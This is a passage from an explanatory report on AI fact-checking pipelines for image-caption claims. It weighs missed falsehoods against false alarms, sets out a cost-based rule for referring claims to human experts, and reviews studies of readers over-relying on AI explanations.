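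The direction of error also depends on the cutoff score above which a post counts as misleading. With a higher cutoff, a pipeline flags fewer true claims but misses more false ones. In *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 mini to score about 2.6 million posts on X from 0 (not misleading) to 1 (extremely misleading). They set the cutoff at 0.86, calibrated against verdicts by the American fact-checkers at PolitiFact.

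Language models therefore do not all err in the same direction. GPT-4o-mini accepted most claims on the Snopes data, while the newer models in VERITAS tended to reject claims they could not look up. Some of this difference comes from the different test sets, and a newsroom would have to measure the direction of error on the kind of claims it checks.

### Errors in public use

Many people now ask chatbots such questions instead of using a purpose-built pipeline. In February 2026 Full Fact began testing chatbots on claims its staff were about to debunk. For each claim, a reporter wrote a neutral question a reader might ask and put it to three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT. Full Fact recorded 39 major errors in the first five months.

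The 39 are entries in a list, and some cover the same mistake by several models. Thirty-three came before Full Fact published its article and six came afterwards. In at least 14 of the 33, a chatbot treated a generated or edited picture or video as real. Examples include an image of a cabin window from a Ryanair flight, an image of Earth from the Artemis II mission, and a picture of Jewish charity ambulances on fire. Many of the others involved genuine footage attributed to the wrong place. Grok mistook footage of a blaze close to Glasgow Central Station for an Iranian strike on Tel Aviv. ChatGPT named the same wrong city and falsely matched the footage to a particular Israeli news report, with a date and a street name.

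Few errors in the list involved doubting something true. Gemini 3.1 Pro said that real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates was AI-generated, and Grok denied that the party Reform UK had said it would keep free prescriptions in Wales. But the trial was bound to find mostly failures to reject false claims, because Full Fact asked about claims it was about to debunk. Full Fact also did not report how many questions it asked, so the 39 errors do not give an error rate. They do show that the chatbots made serious mistakes on current claims, and what kinds of mistakes these were.

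Google and OpenAI objected to the method. Google said Full Fact had used out-of-date models through a developer channel, and that its own retest on the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the claims. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which appears repeatedly in the list, belonged to Google's newest generation at the time. OpenAI said the test did not reproduce the ordinary ChatGPT experience, and that the questions linked to social media posts instead of supplying the image or video files. The links matter because a model that cannot open the post may be judging a picture it has never seen. X did not reply.

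### Where the errors come from

Most of the errors researchers have traced come from the evidence. When Tonglet and colleagues gave Llama 3 the correct context for each picture in 5Pils-OOC, its accuracy rose from 58.2% to 95.9%. Its near-perfect result on accurate captions is unsurprising, because GPT-4 wrote those captions from the same context. Its 92.1% recall on out-of-context captions is better evidence that even an older model can check a caption against the facts once it has them.

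Ou, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Retrieval*, found much the same with DEFAME. They collected 226 image-text claims from the news agency Reuters, all published after the models' training data ended. The language model judged 90.3% of the claims correctly with evidence written by human experts, and 63.7% with the evidence DEFAME found itself. Among DEFAME's errors, 48.8% came from too little evidence and 46.3% from misleading or low-quality evidence. Experts who already know the answer choose evidence that leads to it, so 90.3% is probably more than any search could achieve on those claims. Still, better searching closes much of the gap. Ou and colleagues' own system splits a claim into separate questions, drops unreliable sites and ranks the remaining pages. On another set of new claims it reached 90.2%, against 75.2% for DEFAME, but only 64.1% when it selected pages at random instead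 of ranking them.

Tonglet and colleagues sorted COVE's errors on 5Pils-OOC by cause. In 57.1% of the errors, COVE got something about the picture wrong, and in 36.9% it failed to find information it needed. The missing information was most often the location (27.4% of errors), the date (26.2%) or the event (20.2%). Only 1.2% of errors came from Llama 3 reasoning badly from a correct and sufficient context.

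Wrong facts led mainly to false alarms. More than half of the wrong facts came from irrelevant Wikipedia entries, which COVE attaches especially often to African and South Asian pictures. Such entries caused none of the errors that Tonglet and colleagues found on the synthetic set, where most pictures are Western. COVE is therefore more likely to give a false background to a picture from Ethiopia than to one from France, which makes an accurate caption more likely to conflict with that background. Missing facts can also cause false alarms. If COVE identifies a photo as a fire in Lahore but finds no date, it cannot confirm an accurate caption that gives one.

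Some of this weakness comes from the test, which gave every system only page titles, without publication dates. COVE scored 7.0 out of 100 for dates on 5Pils-OOC, compared with 41.5 on the synthetic set. A pipeline that read whole pages would probably raise fewer false alarms.

A new falsehood is hard to refute by searching, because often no page refutes it until a fact-checker has phoned the council, found the original photographer or compared the picture with a map. Benchmarks made from old fact-checks hide this problem if the model's training data included the answers. On VERITAS, the average error of models without web search rose from about 0.6 on claims from before their training data ended to more than 0.8 on later claims. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it rose from about 0.3 to more than 0.7.

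Full Fact's trial shows the same dependence in public use. After its article on the Ryanair picture appeared, every chatbot that had called the picture real corrected its answer. Grok and one Gemini model used Full Fact's work to correct their answers on the Artemis image, but two other Gemini models did not. In these cases the chatbots repeated a human verdict they had not reached on their own, so the corrections help only people who see the claim after the fact-check is published.

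When a pipeline finds no counter-evidence, its verdict depends on its default. REVEAL, a system by Tariq and Kementchedjhieva, had to judge whether photos showed the renovation of a hospital in Cuttack, India, just before a visit by Prime Minister Narendra Modi. It found reports of the visit but nothing that linked the photos to it, and answered "not enough evidence". This counted as an error on the benchmark because the claim was false, although an expert would rather receive that answer than a guess. In another case, REVEAL treated pictures of ordinary mountain roads as confirmation that a photo showed National Highway 44 in Jammu, and wrongly judged the claim to be true.

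**Pages that repeat the falsehood.** A search for a popular hoax also returns copies of it. In Full Fact's trial, one Gemini model correctly said that there were no reports of Prince William challenging the mayor of London over the city's priorities. It then claimed that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, and cited the kind of fake news articles that Full Fact often debunks. Filtering sources could reduce such errors, but when Tonglet and colleagues limited COVE to a list of reliable sites, its performance fell slightly, presumably because the list also excluded useful pages.

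Searching harder for refutations creates the opposite risk, that a pipeline will reject a true claim. REVEAL adds words such as "hoax" and "fact check" to the claim and gives those search results the most weight. One true claim in the test was that Finland's Kummakivi rock had stood on top of another rock for 11,000 years. REVEAL judged the claim refuted after finding a source that gave 11,500 years. Tariq and Kementchedjhieva suspect that the small difference in numbers, or the word "hoax" in the search results, led to the wrong verdict. A human fact-checker would treat the two figures as agreeing, just as Lead Stories did not let the disputed number of storeys in Lahore affect its verdict.

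RED-DOT and AITR were trained on the synthetic mismatched news photos of NewsCLIPpings, and both scored above 90% on that set. On real posts, they labelled a post out of context whenever the search returned any web captions for its picture, whatever the captions said. They had learned a pattern in the training set that is unrelated to whether a post is true.

The two versions of COVE test the same problem more cleanly, because one uses a classifier trained on synthetic examples and the other uses Llama 3, which had seen only a few worked examples. Given the correct context for real posts, Llama 3 caught 92.1% of the out-of-context captions and the classifier caught 61.4%. The synthetic and real sets contain different kinds of falsehood, which may explain the gap. Tonglet and colleagues note that real miscaptions seldom misidentify the people in the picture, whereas misidentification matters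 a good deal in the synthetic set.

### Why so few tests measure false alarms well

Fact-checkers mostly investigate claims that look false, so their archives contain few true ones. Rothermel and colleagues started from about 398,000 published fact-checks and estimate that about 0.3% of such reviews yield an intact claim. A benchmark built directly from those archives therefore has very few true claims on which to measure false alarms.

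The same imbalance can distort training. In the AVerImaTeC training data, 95.3% of the claims are refuted. After Upravitelev and colleagues trained an open model on this data, its plain accuracy rose from 69.7% to 71.1%, but it correctly labelled only one of the four true claims in the development set, down from three. They suspect that the training biased the model towards "refuted", although four claims are too few to be sure.

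Geng, Tonglet and Gurevych (2025) point out in *M4FC* that many datasets fill the gap with captioned photos from reputable news outlets, which they count as true claims. Those photos differ from social media posts in topic, content and image quality, so a system can score well by recognising professional photography. 5Pils-OOC, M4FC and VERITAS instead use a language model to write true captions for pictures that fact-checkers have already investigated. 5Pils-OOC also pairs each picture with both a true and a false caption, so a system cannot get the answer from the picture alone.

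Generated true claims also have defects. Rothermel and colleagues discarded 23.1% of their corrected claims because nobody would plausibly have shared them. Human reviewers still flagged about 5% of all the claims they saw, mostly because a picture or video was missing. The researchers found no sign that models did better on the corrected claims than on others, but they warn that some corrected claims remain wordy or unnatural.

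Neither substitute is a sample of the honest posts people share, such as a neighbour's photo of a flooded street or a blurred picture of a real protest with a slightly wrong date. Many of these posts have no news coverage and no earlier copy online. A pipeline that rejects what it cannot confirm would do worst on them, and none of these benchmarks measures how often pipelines reject such posts.

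## Which mistake costs more: passing a falsehood or rejecting a truth?

SNIFFER mostly let false captions through and COVE mostly rejected accurate ones, so an editor choosing between them has to decide how bad each mistake is. That depends heavily on where the pipeline runs, which determines how many of the posts are false and what happens to those it doesn't flag.

### The harm of a miss

When a pipeline labels a false post true, the post keeps circulating, as it would have done anyway, and gains an endorsement. The harm from that circulation varies greatly from post to post. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, a study with the University of Westminster, graded 112 items that AI tools had generated or altered, including videos, fabricated audio, images and false chatbot answers. People across the UK saw them tens of millions of times between January 2025 and March 2026.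 The researchers judged that 94 items left a substantively false impression and 18 were only narrowly inaccurate. They judged that 46 of the 112 could cause or contribute to a specific harm, such as vigilante violence, losses to a scam or damage to health, and that the other 66 had little or no such potential.

These are judgements about potential harm, not counts of people hurt, and the researchers call the dataset a snapshot. It also leaves out posts like the Lahore one, where the photo is genuine. According to Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026), AI-generated falsehoods make up nearly a quarter of what the organisation checks, so most of its work concerns other material. Even so, the split between 46 and 66 is a reason not to give every miss the same penalty. A penalty that suits a rumour that could start a riot would be far too high for more than half of these items.

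Much of the potential harm is also spread across many people. The researchers counted 39 outcomes that could affect all or much of society, and one that could affect a particular person. A voter misled by a fake video may never find out, so the company whose software passed the video is unlikely to receive a complaint. Someone whose honest post is labeled "false" will notice at once. A developer who learns about errors from complaints will therefore tend to hear about false alarms and underestimate misses.

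The harm from passing a falsehood also depends on timing. Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026), drawing on another Full Fact report, describes a deepfake that appeared three days before Ireland's 2025 presidential vote and falsely claimed that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn. The video drew hundreds of thousands of views within days. Connolly still won, but a pipeline that endorsed the video during those three days would have done far more harm than one that endorsed it a month later.

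A pipeline that passes a false claim adds to the harm by endorsing it. *Taxonomy of Risks on Automated Fact-Checking Systems Considering its Propagation* (Yajima, Oka and Okubo, 2026) describes how someone could exploit that endorsement. A person who wants advertising revenue from the claim that yesterday's earthquake was artificial submits it to a fact-checking system, changes a few words and resubmits it until the system returns "true", then posts the claim with the verdict. If a pipeline passed only 3% of false claims and each rewording were an independent attempt, fifty attempts would produce at least one "true" about 78% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a pipeline that has found a solid refutation will probably keep finding it, but a low average miss rate still offers less protection against a persistent user than it appears to.

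A politician caught on camera could use the same trick in reverse, resubmitting the genuine footage until some version came back as "false". Yajima and colleagues' taxonomy puts both errors under one heading, "misjudgment". It lists 32 risks in three stages: causes such as hallucination, hazardous situations such as a wrong verdict, and harms such as defamation and false rumours. They tested the list by working through the design of DEFAME on paper, and they leave the size of each risk to future work. The taxonomy is therefore useful as a checklist, but it can't show which mistake does more harm.

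### The harm of a false alarm

Both mistakes can defame people, so defamation alone doesn't settle which is worse. Rejecting a true post tells readers that an honest person has spread a falsehood, which is the most obvious way to cause the defamation that Yajima and colleagues list. One of their examples of fake news is the 2016 rumour that tied a pizza restaurant to criminal activity and led to a shooting there. A pipeline that passed this rumour as true would have defamed the restaurant.

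False alarms also discredit evidence of real events. If a pipeline labels a genuine photo of a flood or a police beating "out of context", readers have a reason to ignore it, and the people in the photo lose evidence of what happened to them. COVE would probably make this mistake more often with pictures from Africa and South Asia. The harm is hard to measure because fact-checkers rarely write about genuine pictures that software has dismissed.

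A photo that Ro Khanna, a member of the US Congress, posted on 28 November 2026 shows how easily a true post can look false. In it, his father was watching a football game on television. When Lead Stories ran the photo through OpenAI's verification tool, the tool detected SynthID, an invisible watermark that OpenAI's image tools add to their output. The next day Khanna explained on X that he had used AI to blur some family photos for privacy, and he posted a version with those photos blocked out instead. Lead Stories' *AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was Caused by Privacy Blurring* (2026) reports that this version carried no watermark and that a separate detector judged it unlikely to be AI-generated.

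The watermark detector correctly found that an AI tool had processed the image, but a pipeline that treated the watermark as proof that the scene was invented would have been wrong. Khanna cleared up the doubt within a day because he had the original file, a large audience and a reason to reply. Someone who had blurred protesters' faces before posting, a common and sensible precaution, might not want to release the original.

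Readers also tend to doubt true information already. *Fact-check? True!* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites an analysis of 67 experimental articles in which people were worse at recognising true news than false news. The paper also examines posts that people on X asked Grok to check in January and February 2026. Of the 19,042 posts that Grok judged either true or false, it judged 51.4% true. This figure depends on Grok being right, but a second AI system, Perplexity, gave a similar share of true verdicts on a smaller sample. About a quarter of the queries seem to have been rhetorical, but leaving them out barely changed the result.

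X has no good way to reassure these doubters. It shows Community Notes, short comments that users write and rate, under a post only if their writers judged the post misleading. Contributors wrote 2,981 notes confirming posts in the sample, but X displayed none of them. A false alarm on such a platform adds to doubts that many readers already have, with little to counter them.

### Labels also change belief in posts that have none

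Both errors can affect more than the post in question. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2026) showed this with labels that say an image is AI-generated. In the study, 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union judged 24 posts, six for each combination of a true or false claim and an AI-generated or human-made image. One group saw no labels, and another saw correct labels on every AI-generated image. In the last group, a third of the posts had a wrong label or wrongly lacked one.

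As intended, the labels helped participants reject false claims that came with AI-generated images, but only slightly. Participants correctly rejected these claims 84.9% of the time with a label and 82.1% without one. But people who saw labels also believed fewer of the true claims that came with AI-generated images, and more of the false claims that came with genuine photos. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones than people who saw no labels. Even wrong labels did not stop participants from using the presence or absence of a label as a clue to whether a claim was true.

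The overall loss was small and only just reached statistical significance. An earlier study of AI labels on headlines found no spillover to unlabelled ones. The researchers also wrote the captions for the true claims with AI-generated images themselves, because they found too few real examples. The label described how an image was made, whereas a pipeline's verdict is about the claim. Verdict labels may well have a stronger effect, since readers have more reason to treat them as a judgement of truth. Wack and Warren cite a 2020 experiment in which warnings on some false headlines made people rate the unmarked headlines as more accurate, which its researchers named the implied truth effect.

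If that effect carries over, a pipeline that only attaches warnings still makes every falsehood it misses seem slightly more credible. Each false alarm also leads some readers to distrust a source that was right. Höltervennhoff and colleagues asked participants which labelling mistake was worse. Nearly half (47.5%) called them equally bad, 33.6% chose the missing label on an AI-generated image, and 17.4% chose the wrong label on a genuine one. Participants therefore leaned towards the miss as the worse error, though the question concerned labels about an image's origin.

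### A rule for choosing a verdict

Once someone has put a number on each harm, simple arithmetic gives the best verdict. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) applies this cost-based approach to routing support requests and credits it to Elkan. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, uses the same rule for removing toxic comments.

Let p be the probability that a claim is false, c_miss the cost of a miss and c_FA the cost of a false alarm. Labelling the claim true does harm only if it is false, so the expected cost is p × c_miss. Labelling it false does harm only if it is true, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FA. The "false" label is the cheaper choice when

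p > c_FA / (c_FA + c_miss).

If passing a falsehood and rejecting a truth are equally harmful, the pipeline should reject a claim when its probability of being false exceeds 0.5. If passing a falsehood is twice as harmful, the cutoff drops to one third, and the pipeline should reject some claims that are more likely true than false.

Referral adds another option, at a fixed cost d for the expert's work. It is cheaper than the "true" label when d is less than p × c_miss, and cheaper than the "false" label when d is less than (1 − p) × c_FA. The pipeline should therefore refer a claim when p lies between

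d / c_miss and 1 − d / c_FA.

If c_miss = 10, c_FA = 5 and d = 1, the pipeline should label claims true when p is below 0.10, label them false when p is above 0.80, and refer everything in between. At p = 0.5, a "true" label has an expected cost of 5, a "false" label 2.5 and a referral 1. Approving a claim requires a probability above 90% that it is true, but rejecting one requires only a probability above 80% that it is false, because c_miss is larger than c_FA.

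The example's units can be converted to dollars. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), researchers paid about $7.50 per claim to have people verify statements from chatbot answers from scratch. If a referral costs that much, the example values a miss at $75 and a false alarm at $37.50. Tracing a photograph may well cost more than $7.50, and $75 is surely too low a value for missing a false report, three days before an election, that a candidate has withdrawn.

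The Full Fact results suggest that c_miss should change with the claim. For a harmless picture, with c_miss = 1 and the other costs unchanged, referral is never worthwhile, and the pipeline should label the claim false only if the probability that it is false exceeds 0.83. For a claim that could start a riot, with c_miss = 100, referral becomes worthwhile at a probability of 0.01, so an expert should see almost anything the pipeline would otherwise approve. This supports human review of dangerous claims much more than human review of everything.

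*FakeSpotter* (2026) describes a misinformation tool whose results provide real probabilities for trying the rule. The tool sorts texts into six risk bands, and its developers used 153 test items to measure the share that were false in each band. The share was 9% in the safest band and 85% and 88% in the two riskiest. If a miss costs 10, a false alarm 5 and a referral 1, the rule would approve the safest band, reject the two riskiest and refer the 57 items in the middle three. The total cost would be 127 units: 30 for three misses, 40 for eight false alarms and 57 for the referrals. Without referral, making the better choice between approving and rejecting each band would cost 235 in total.

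That saving is somewhat overstated, because the calculation uses the same items to set the policy and to score it. The safest band has only 35 items, so its true share of falsehoods could easily exceed the 10% cutoff. The band names would also mislead an editor who didn't know the measured shares of falsehoods, because the tool describes its second-safest band as likely true when 32% of the items in it were false.

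### What the rule needs from the machine and the expert

The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the claims the pipeline gives a 0.8 probability of being false really are false. Language models tend to be too confident. Yadav compared a cheap commercial model's scores with the share of human raters who had called each comment toxic. When the model reported 0.97, on average only 49% of raters agreed. Such overconfidence keeps the claims that most need an expert from reaching one. Under the example costs, a claim with a true probability of 0.49 should be referred, but a pipeline that reported 0.97 would label it false without review.

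Developers can correct part of this if they have labelled examples. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) found all six general-purpose language models it tested on content moderation overconfident. Adjusting a single number per model cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6 without changing any decisions. For Yadav's model, a more flexible correction only halved the error on ordinary traffic. A correction fitted to last year's claims may also fail on breaking news, where the evidence is different.

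The rule also assumes the expert is never wrong. Wack and Warren cite a study in which three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts from X and agreed only 59.3% of the time. Disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that someone erred, since many posts are partly true. Yadav treats the human moderation decision as authoritative but warns that it may not reflect an objective truth.

*NewsBench* (2026) gives more direct evidence of expert mistakes. It compared an AI judge's ratings of news claims with those of domain experts, and the AI judge seemed to reject too many valid claims. Fact-checkers then reviewed more than 200 claims that the AI judge had called false and the experts had called true. In 60% of them, the AI judge was right or had found a real ambiguity. One claim, for instance, was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. Many apparent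 false alarms were therefore at least partly the experts' errors, though the remaining 40% were the AI judge's.

The rule can also account for the expert's errors. Suppose the expert gets one verdict in ten wrong, whether the claim is true or false. The cost of a referral rises from 1 to 1 plus a tenth of the cost of an error. With the same numbers as before, the range for referral shrinks from 0.10–0.80 to about 0.16–0.64. If the expert is wrong three times in ten, it shrinks to about 0.29–0.38, and referral is rarely worthwhile. The value of keeping a human in charge therefore depends on how accurate that person is on the claims that are hard for the machine.

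### How the share of false posts changes the choice

Many pipelines return only a label, without a usable probability. An editor can still compare them by their recall and the base rate, which is the share of false claims among all the claims they are shown. On the real-world posts, COVE with Llama 3 had a miss rate 57.2 percentage points lower than SNIFFER's and a false-alarm rate 53.4 points higher. Multiplying each difference by the number of false or true posts shows that COVE is the cheaper choice only if

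c_miss / c_FA > 0.93 × (1 − base rate) / base rate.

The table applies this to 1,000 posts from different sources, on the assumption that both systems keep the same recall everywhere.

| Source of the posts | Share false | Misses COVE avoids | False alarms COVE adds | COVE is cheaper if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that professional fact-checkers publish on | 92% | 526 | 43 | 0.08 false alarms |
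| The real-world test set | 50% | 286 | 267 | 0.93 false alarms |
| Posts that X users ask Grok to check | 48.6% | 278 | 274 | 0.99 false alarms |
| A feed with one false post in ten | 10% | 57 | 481 | 8.4 false alarms |
| A feed with one false post in a hundred | 1% | 6 | 529 | 92 false alarms |

The first figure comes from Wack and Warren's count across 39 fact-checking organisations, which rated 8% of claims true. The row counts all other claims as false, although some were partly true. The third figure comes from Grok's verdicts. The two figures differ because of how claims are selected, since Grok answers whatever users ask. Wisconsin Watch, an American outlet that also answers readers' questions, rated 73.7% of claims true.

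An editor should also ask whether either system is better than none. *Evaluating AI capabilities in detecting conspiracy theories on YouTube* (2025) does this by comparing each model's expected cost with that of the best "dummy" classifier, one that gives every video the same label. If a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, as in the worked example, labelling nothing has a lower expected cost than SNIFFER or COVE when fewer than about 21% of posts are false. SNIFFER has the lowest expected cost from there to about 32%, and COVE from 32% to just under 50%. Above that, labelling everything false has the lowest. Both systems are old, and better ones would be worth using over a wider range, but a benchmark score alone wouldn't show that a system can be worse than none at some base rates.

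More recent models have the same problem when they reject too many true claims. Chuai and colleagues tested their GPT-5.4 mini classifier on 2,159 claims that PolitiFact had rated, of which 91% were false or mostly false. It recognised 92.3% of those and 52.2% of the true or mostly true ones. Because true claims were scarce, 95% of its "false" labels were correct. On a feed where one post in ten was false, only about 18% of its "false" labels would be correct at the same recognition rates. A developer who gave a platform the 95% figure would greatly overstate how reliable the labels would be on that feed.

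### Which ranking fits which use

One argument for treating a missed falsehood as the worse error is that its harm can be irreversible. A false post that spreads before an election or during a riot does its damage before anyone can correct it, and an official-looking "true" verdict removes the reader's main reason to hesitate. The worst misses in the Full Fact dataset could also affect a large part of society, whereas a false alarm usually harms one poster and their audience.

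Rejecting a truth is arguably the worse mistake. If the pipeline doesn't flag a false post, the post spreads about as far as it would have without the pipeline, whereas wrongly flagging a true post creates a new harm to someone who told the truth. Honest posts also greatly outnumber false ones on most feeds, so even a modest false-alarm rate harms many honest people. And readers who learn that the warnings are unreliable may start ignoring the correct ones.

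These arguments mostly apply to different products. The argument from silence fails once a pipeline labels a false post "true", because the pipeline has then endorsed the falsehood. It is also weaker if warnings on other posts make unmarked ones look safe. The argument from irreversibility is weaker for the 66 items in Full Fact's dataset that had little potential for harm.

For a platform that labels posts automatically, false alarms will usually matter more than misses. The pipeline checks every post, most posts are probably honest, and leaving a post unlabelled endorses it at most implicitly. For the same reason, the YouTube study aimed mainly to minimise wrongly flagged videos while still catching a reasonable share of the conspiracy content. If one post in ten is false, a platform should prefer COVE to SNIFFER only if it thinks a miss is more than 8.4 times as bad as a false alarm. That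 is implausible for a harmless joke but plausible for a false cure or a call to violence, which is a reason to use a lower cutoff for flagging posts on those subjects alone.

In a newsroom that uses the pipeline to find leads, an expert checks each flag before anyone publishes. A false alarm then wastes a check but doesn't damage the newsroom's reputation, so catching more falsehoods is worth a lot of wasted effort. At $7.50 a check, moving from SNIFFER to COVE on a feed with one false post in ten would cost about $63 in wasted checks for each extra falsehood caught. That may be worth paying to catch a dangerous rumour. But COVE would flag 686 of every 1,000 posts, far more than an organisation like Full Fact has the staff to examine. The newsroom would need to choose among them by other criteria, such as reach or potential for harm.

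The same newsroom should rank the errors differently when it wants to publish a reader's photo. If the pipeline wrongly approves the photo, the newsroom publishes it under its own name and loses the trust that Nakov and colleagues thought fact-checkers depend on. If the pipeline rejects a genuine photo, the newsroom loses a good story and the public may lose evidence. Because both errors are serious and the newsroom handles few such photos, d is small by comparison and the rule sends almost all of them to a person.

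Breaking news makes both mistakes more harmful. Yajima and colleagues report that after an earthquake in Kumamoto, Japan, a hoax that a lion had escaped from the zoo caused severe anxiety among survivors. A pipeline that confirmed the hoax would have made things worse. But if a lion had really escaped, labelling the warning false could have led to a death. Evidence is also scarcest in the first minutes, so the pipeline's probabilities tend to fall in the middle, where the basic rule favours referral.

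Referral takes time, however, and the basic rule leaves this out. On the posts that X users had asked Grok about, Grok replied after a median of 59 seconds. The few Community Notes that X displayed appeared a median of 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. Let w be the share of a false post's harm that happens while the post waits, unlabelled, for the expert. Referral then costs d + p × w × c_miss, and the range in which it is the cheapest option becomes

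d / (c_miss × (1 − w)) to (c_FA − d) / (c_FA + w × c_miss).

With the values from the worked example and half the harm done before the expert answers, the pipeline should refer only claims with p between 0.20 and 0.40, instead of 0.10 to 0.80. If 70% of the harm comes first, the pipeline should refer nothing and label every claim itself, with one third as the cutoff. Nakov and colleagues noted that some viral claims do most of their spreading within ten minutes, so the fastest rumours could realistically do this much harm before an expert answers. A newsroom can keep referral worthwhile by having an expert on duty who answers in minutes, or by marking the post "not yet verified" while it waits, if readers hold off sharing it as a result.

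## Do the explanations help people notice when the system is wrong?

Referral and human review are worthwhile only if the reviewer notices when the pipeline is wrong. An explanation might help by giving the reviewer something to check, or it might make a wrong verdict more convincing. In most experiments that tested this, explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI whether or not it was right. Researchers call accepting a system's wrong output over-reliance. People accepted fewer wrong verdicts when they could read the underlying evidence, but they still accepted many.

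### A test without wrong verdicts

The best result for image-text claims comes from a test that left out the system's mistakes. Tonglet and colleagues tested whether the output for one false caption would help people judge later captions for the same picture. They took 30 out-of-context images from the synthetic set and prepared three new captions for each. Of these 90 captions, 22 were accurate and 68 were out of context. Six students first judged the captions knowing only that an earlier caption had been false. They then judged them again, three with the context COVE had recovered and three with SNIFFER's explanation of what was wrong with the earlier caption. The students were told not to search online.

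Tonglet and colleagues scored the majority answer in each group of three. Accuracy rose from 34.4% to 85.6% with COVE's context and from 38.9% to 60.0% with SNIFFER's explanations. Both groups started low because they accepted most captions, and most captions were false. Answering "out of context" every time would have scored 75.6%, better than the SNIFFER group's final result. With COVE's context, the students recognised all 22 accurate captions and 55 of the 68 false ones. No majority answer changed from right to wrong with COVE's context, but SNIFFER's explanations caused some to do so.

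Three people per group is a very small sample, and the test used cases that favored COVE. The system had correctly rejected the earlier caption of every image, and COVE had filled in at least six of its seven items for each. On real-world posts, wrong or missing items caused most of COVE's errors. The share of "highly confident" answers from students also rose from 12.6% to 58.9%. That confidence was mostly justified here, but the study doesn't show whether the students would have doubted a context that named the wrong city.

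### When the verdict is wrong

Lakara and colleagues' test of MAD-Sherlock included only two cases where the system was wrong. They showed 30 volunteers ten pairs of pictures and captions, half of them misinformation. The volunteers, who could not go online, judged each pair and rated their confidence, then read MAD-Sherlock's answer and explanation and judged again. Their average accuracy rose from 60.3% to 76.7%, while MAD-Sherlock alone scored 80%.

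In one of the two wrong cases, MAD-Sherlock accepted a false caption, and six participants switched from a correct answer to agree with it. (The paper calls this 5% of participants, but six out of 30 is 20%.) In the other, it rejected a true caption, and half of the participants switched from right to wrong. Some of the rest had been wrong from the start and became more confident after reading the explanation, so more than half of those who began with the right answer must have abandoned it. With only one case of each kind, the gap between 20% and 50% may be due to the particular pictures. Lakara and colleagues also had no group that saw only the verdict, so their study can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the verdict alone.

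Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, made that kind of comparison with text claims. They divided 80 crowdworkers into five groups of 16 and gave each person 20 claims, half of them true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia to fool readers. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, gave a verdict and a short explanation based on ten Wikipedia passages, and was right on 78% of the claims. The table gives the participants' accuracy, split by whether the AI's verdict was right or wrong. Three of the groups never saw that verdict.

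| What the participants saw | Accuracy where the AI was right (%) | Accuracy where the AI was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61 | 49 |
| The claim and ten Wikipedia passages | 79 | 54 |
| The AI's verdict and explanation | 87 | 35 |
| The AI's arguments for and against the claim | 73 | 56 |
| The passages together with the verdict and explanation | 87 | 43 |

Across all claims, people were about as accurate with the explanations as with the passages (74% against 73%), and they took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But on the claims the AI got wrong, people with an explanation did worse than people with no help. They also spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so the errors do not seem to have made them pause. In their comments, many said that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, even where the quotation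 or the reasoning was faulty. Others knew nothing about the subject and trusted it.

Showing people arguments for both sides reduced over-reliance, but it also reduced accuracy on claims the AI got right, from 87% to 73%. The model could argue well for false claims. For example, when asked to support the claim that Joe Torre ranked third among baseball managers by number of wins, it made up the third-place ranking, although the same number of wins put him fifth. On claims the AI got wrong, showing the passages and the explanation together gave a result between those of showing either one alone. With 16 people per group and only four or five wrong explanations each, that ordering is uncertain.

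The largest experiment had the least encouraging result. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 2,159 people in the United States 40 real political headlines with their pictures, half true and half false. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. In both groups, some saw no fact-check, some saw one from ChatGPT 3.5, some could choose whether to open the ChatGPT one, and some saw one written by humans.

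ChatGPT labelled 90% of the false headlines false, but its fact-checks did not make people better at telling true headlines from false ones. DeVerna and colleagues measured this ability as the share of true headlines people believed minus the share of false headlines they believed. It fell by 4.5 percentage points with ChatGPT's fact-checks, a change too small to distinguish from chance, and rose by 18 points with human fact-checks.

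Almost all the benefit of the human fact-checks came from true headlines, which people became 15.6 points more likely to believe. Belief in the false ones hardly changed. ChatGPT could not provide much of that benefit because it confirmed only three of the 20 true headlines. It was unsure about 13 and called four false, and belief in those four fell by 12.75 points. A system that is good at catching falsehoods may therefore do little for readers if it seldom confirms true claims. The comparison also doesn't show that people trust humans more than machines, because participants in the human condition did not know who had written the fact-checks, and those fact-checks were presumably right far more often.

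People who opened ChatGPT's fact-checks were 29 points more likely than those who didn't to believe headlines it had correctly labelled false. Participants chose whether to open the fact-checks, so the gap may only reflect differences between the people who did and those who didn't.

### Evidence beside the verdict

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 crowdworkers eight text claims each from fact-checking sites. The same page showed a verdict from a small open model, a certainty percentage and two evidence documents that participants could click to open. Half of the verdicts were wrong. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, a second saw an explanation of why the model was more or less certain, and a third saw neither. Participants had five minutes to choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research, which resembles the choice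 between publishing a verdict and referring the claim.

Participants followed the AI's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% of the time when it was wrong. The explanations made no significant difference to either figure. They followed wrong verdicts 39.5% of the time with an explanation of the verdict, 32.1% with an explanation of the uncertainty and 35.5% with no explanation. They said they had relied on the evidence in 67.8% of their decisions and on the explanation in 51.8%. About two thirds of them opened both documents for every claim.

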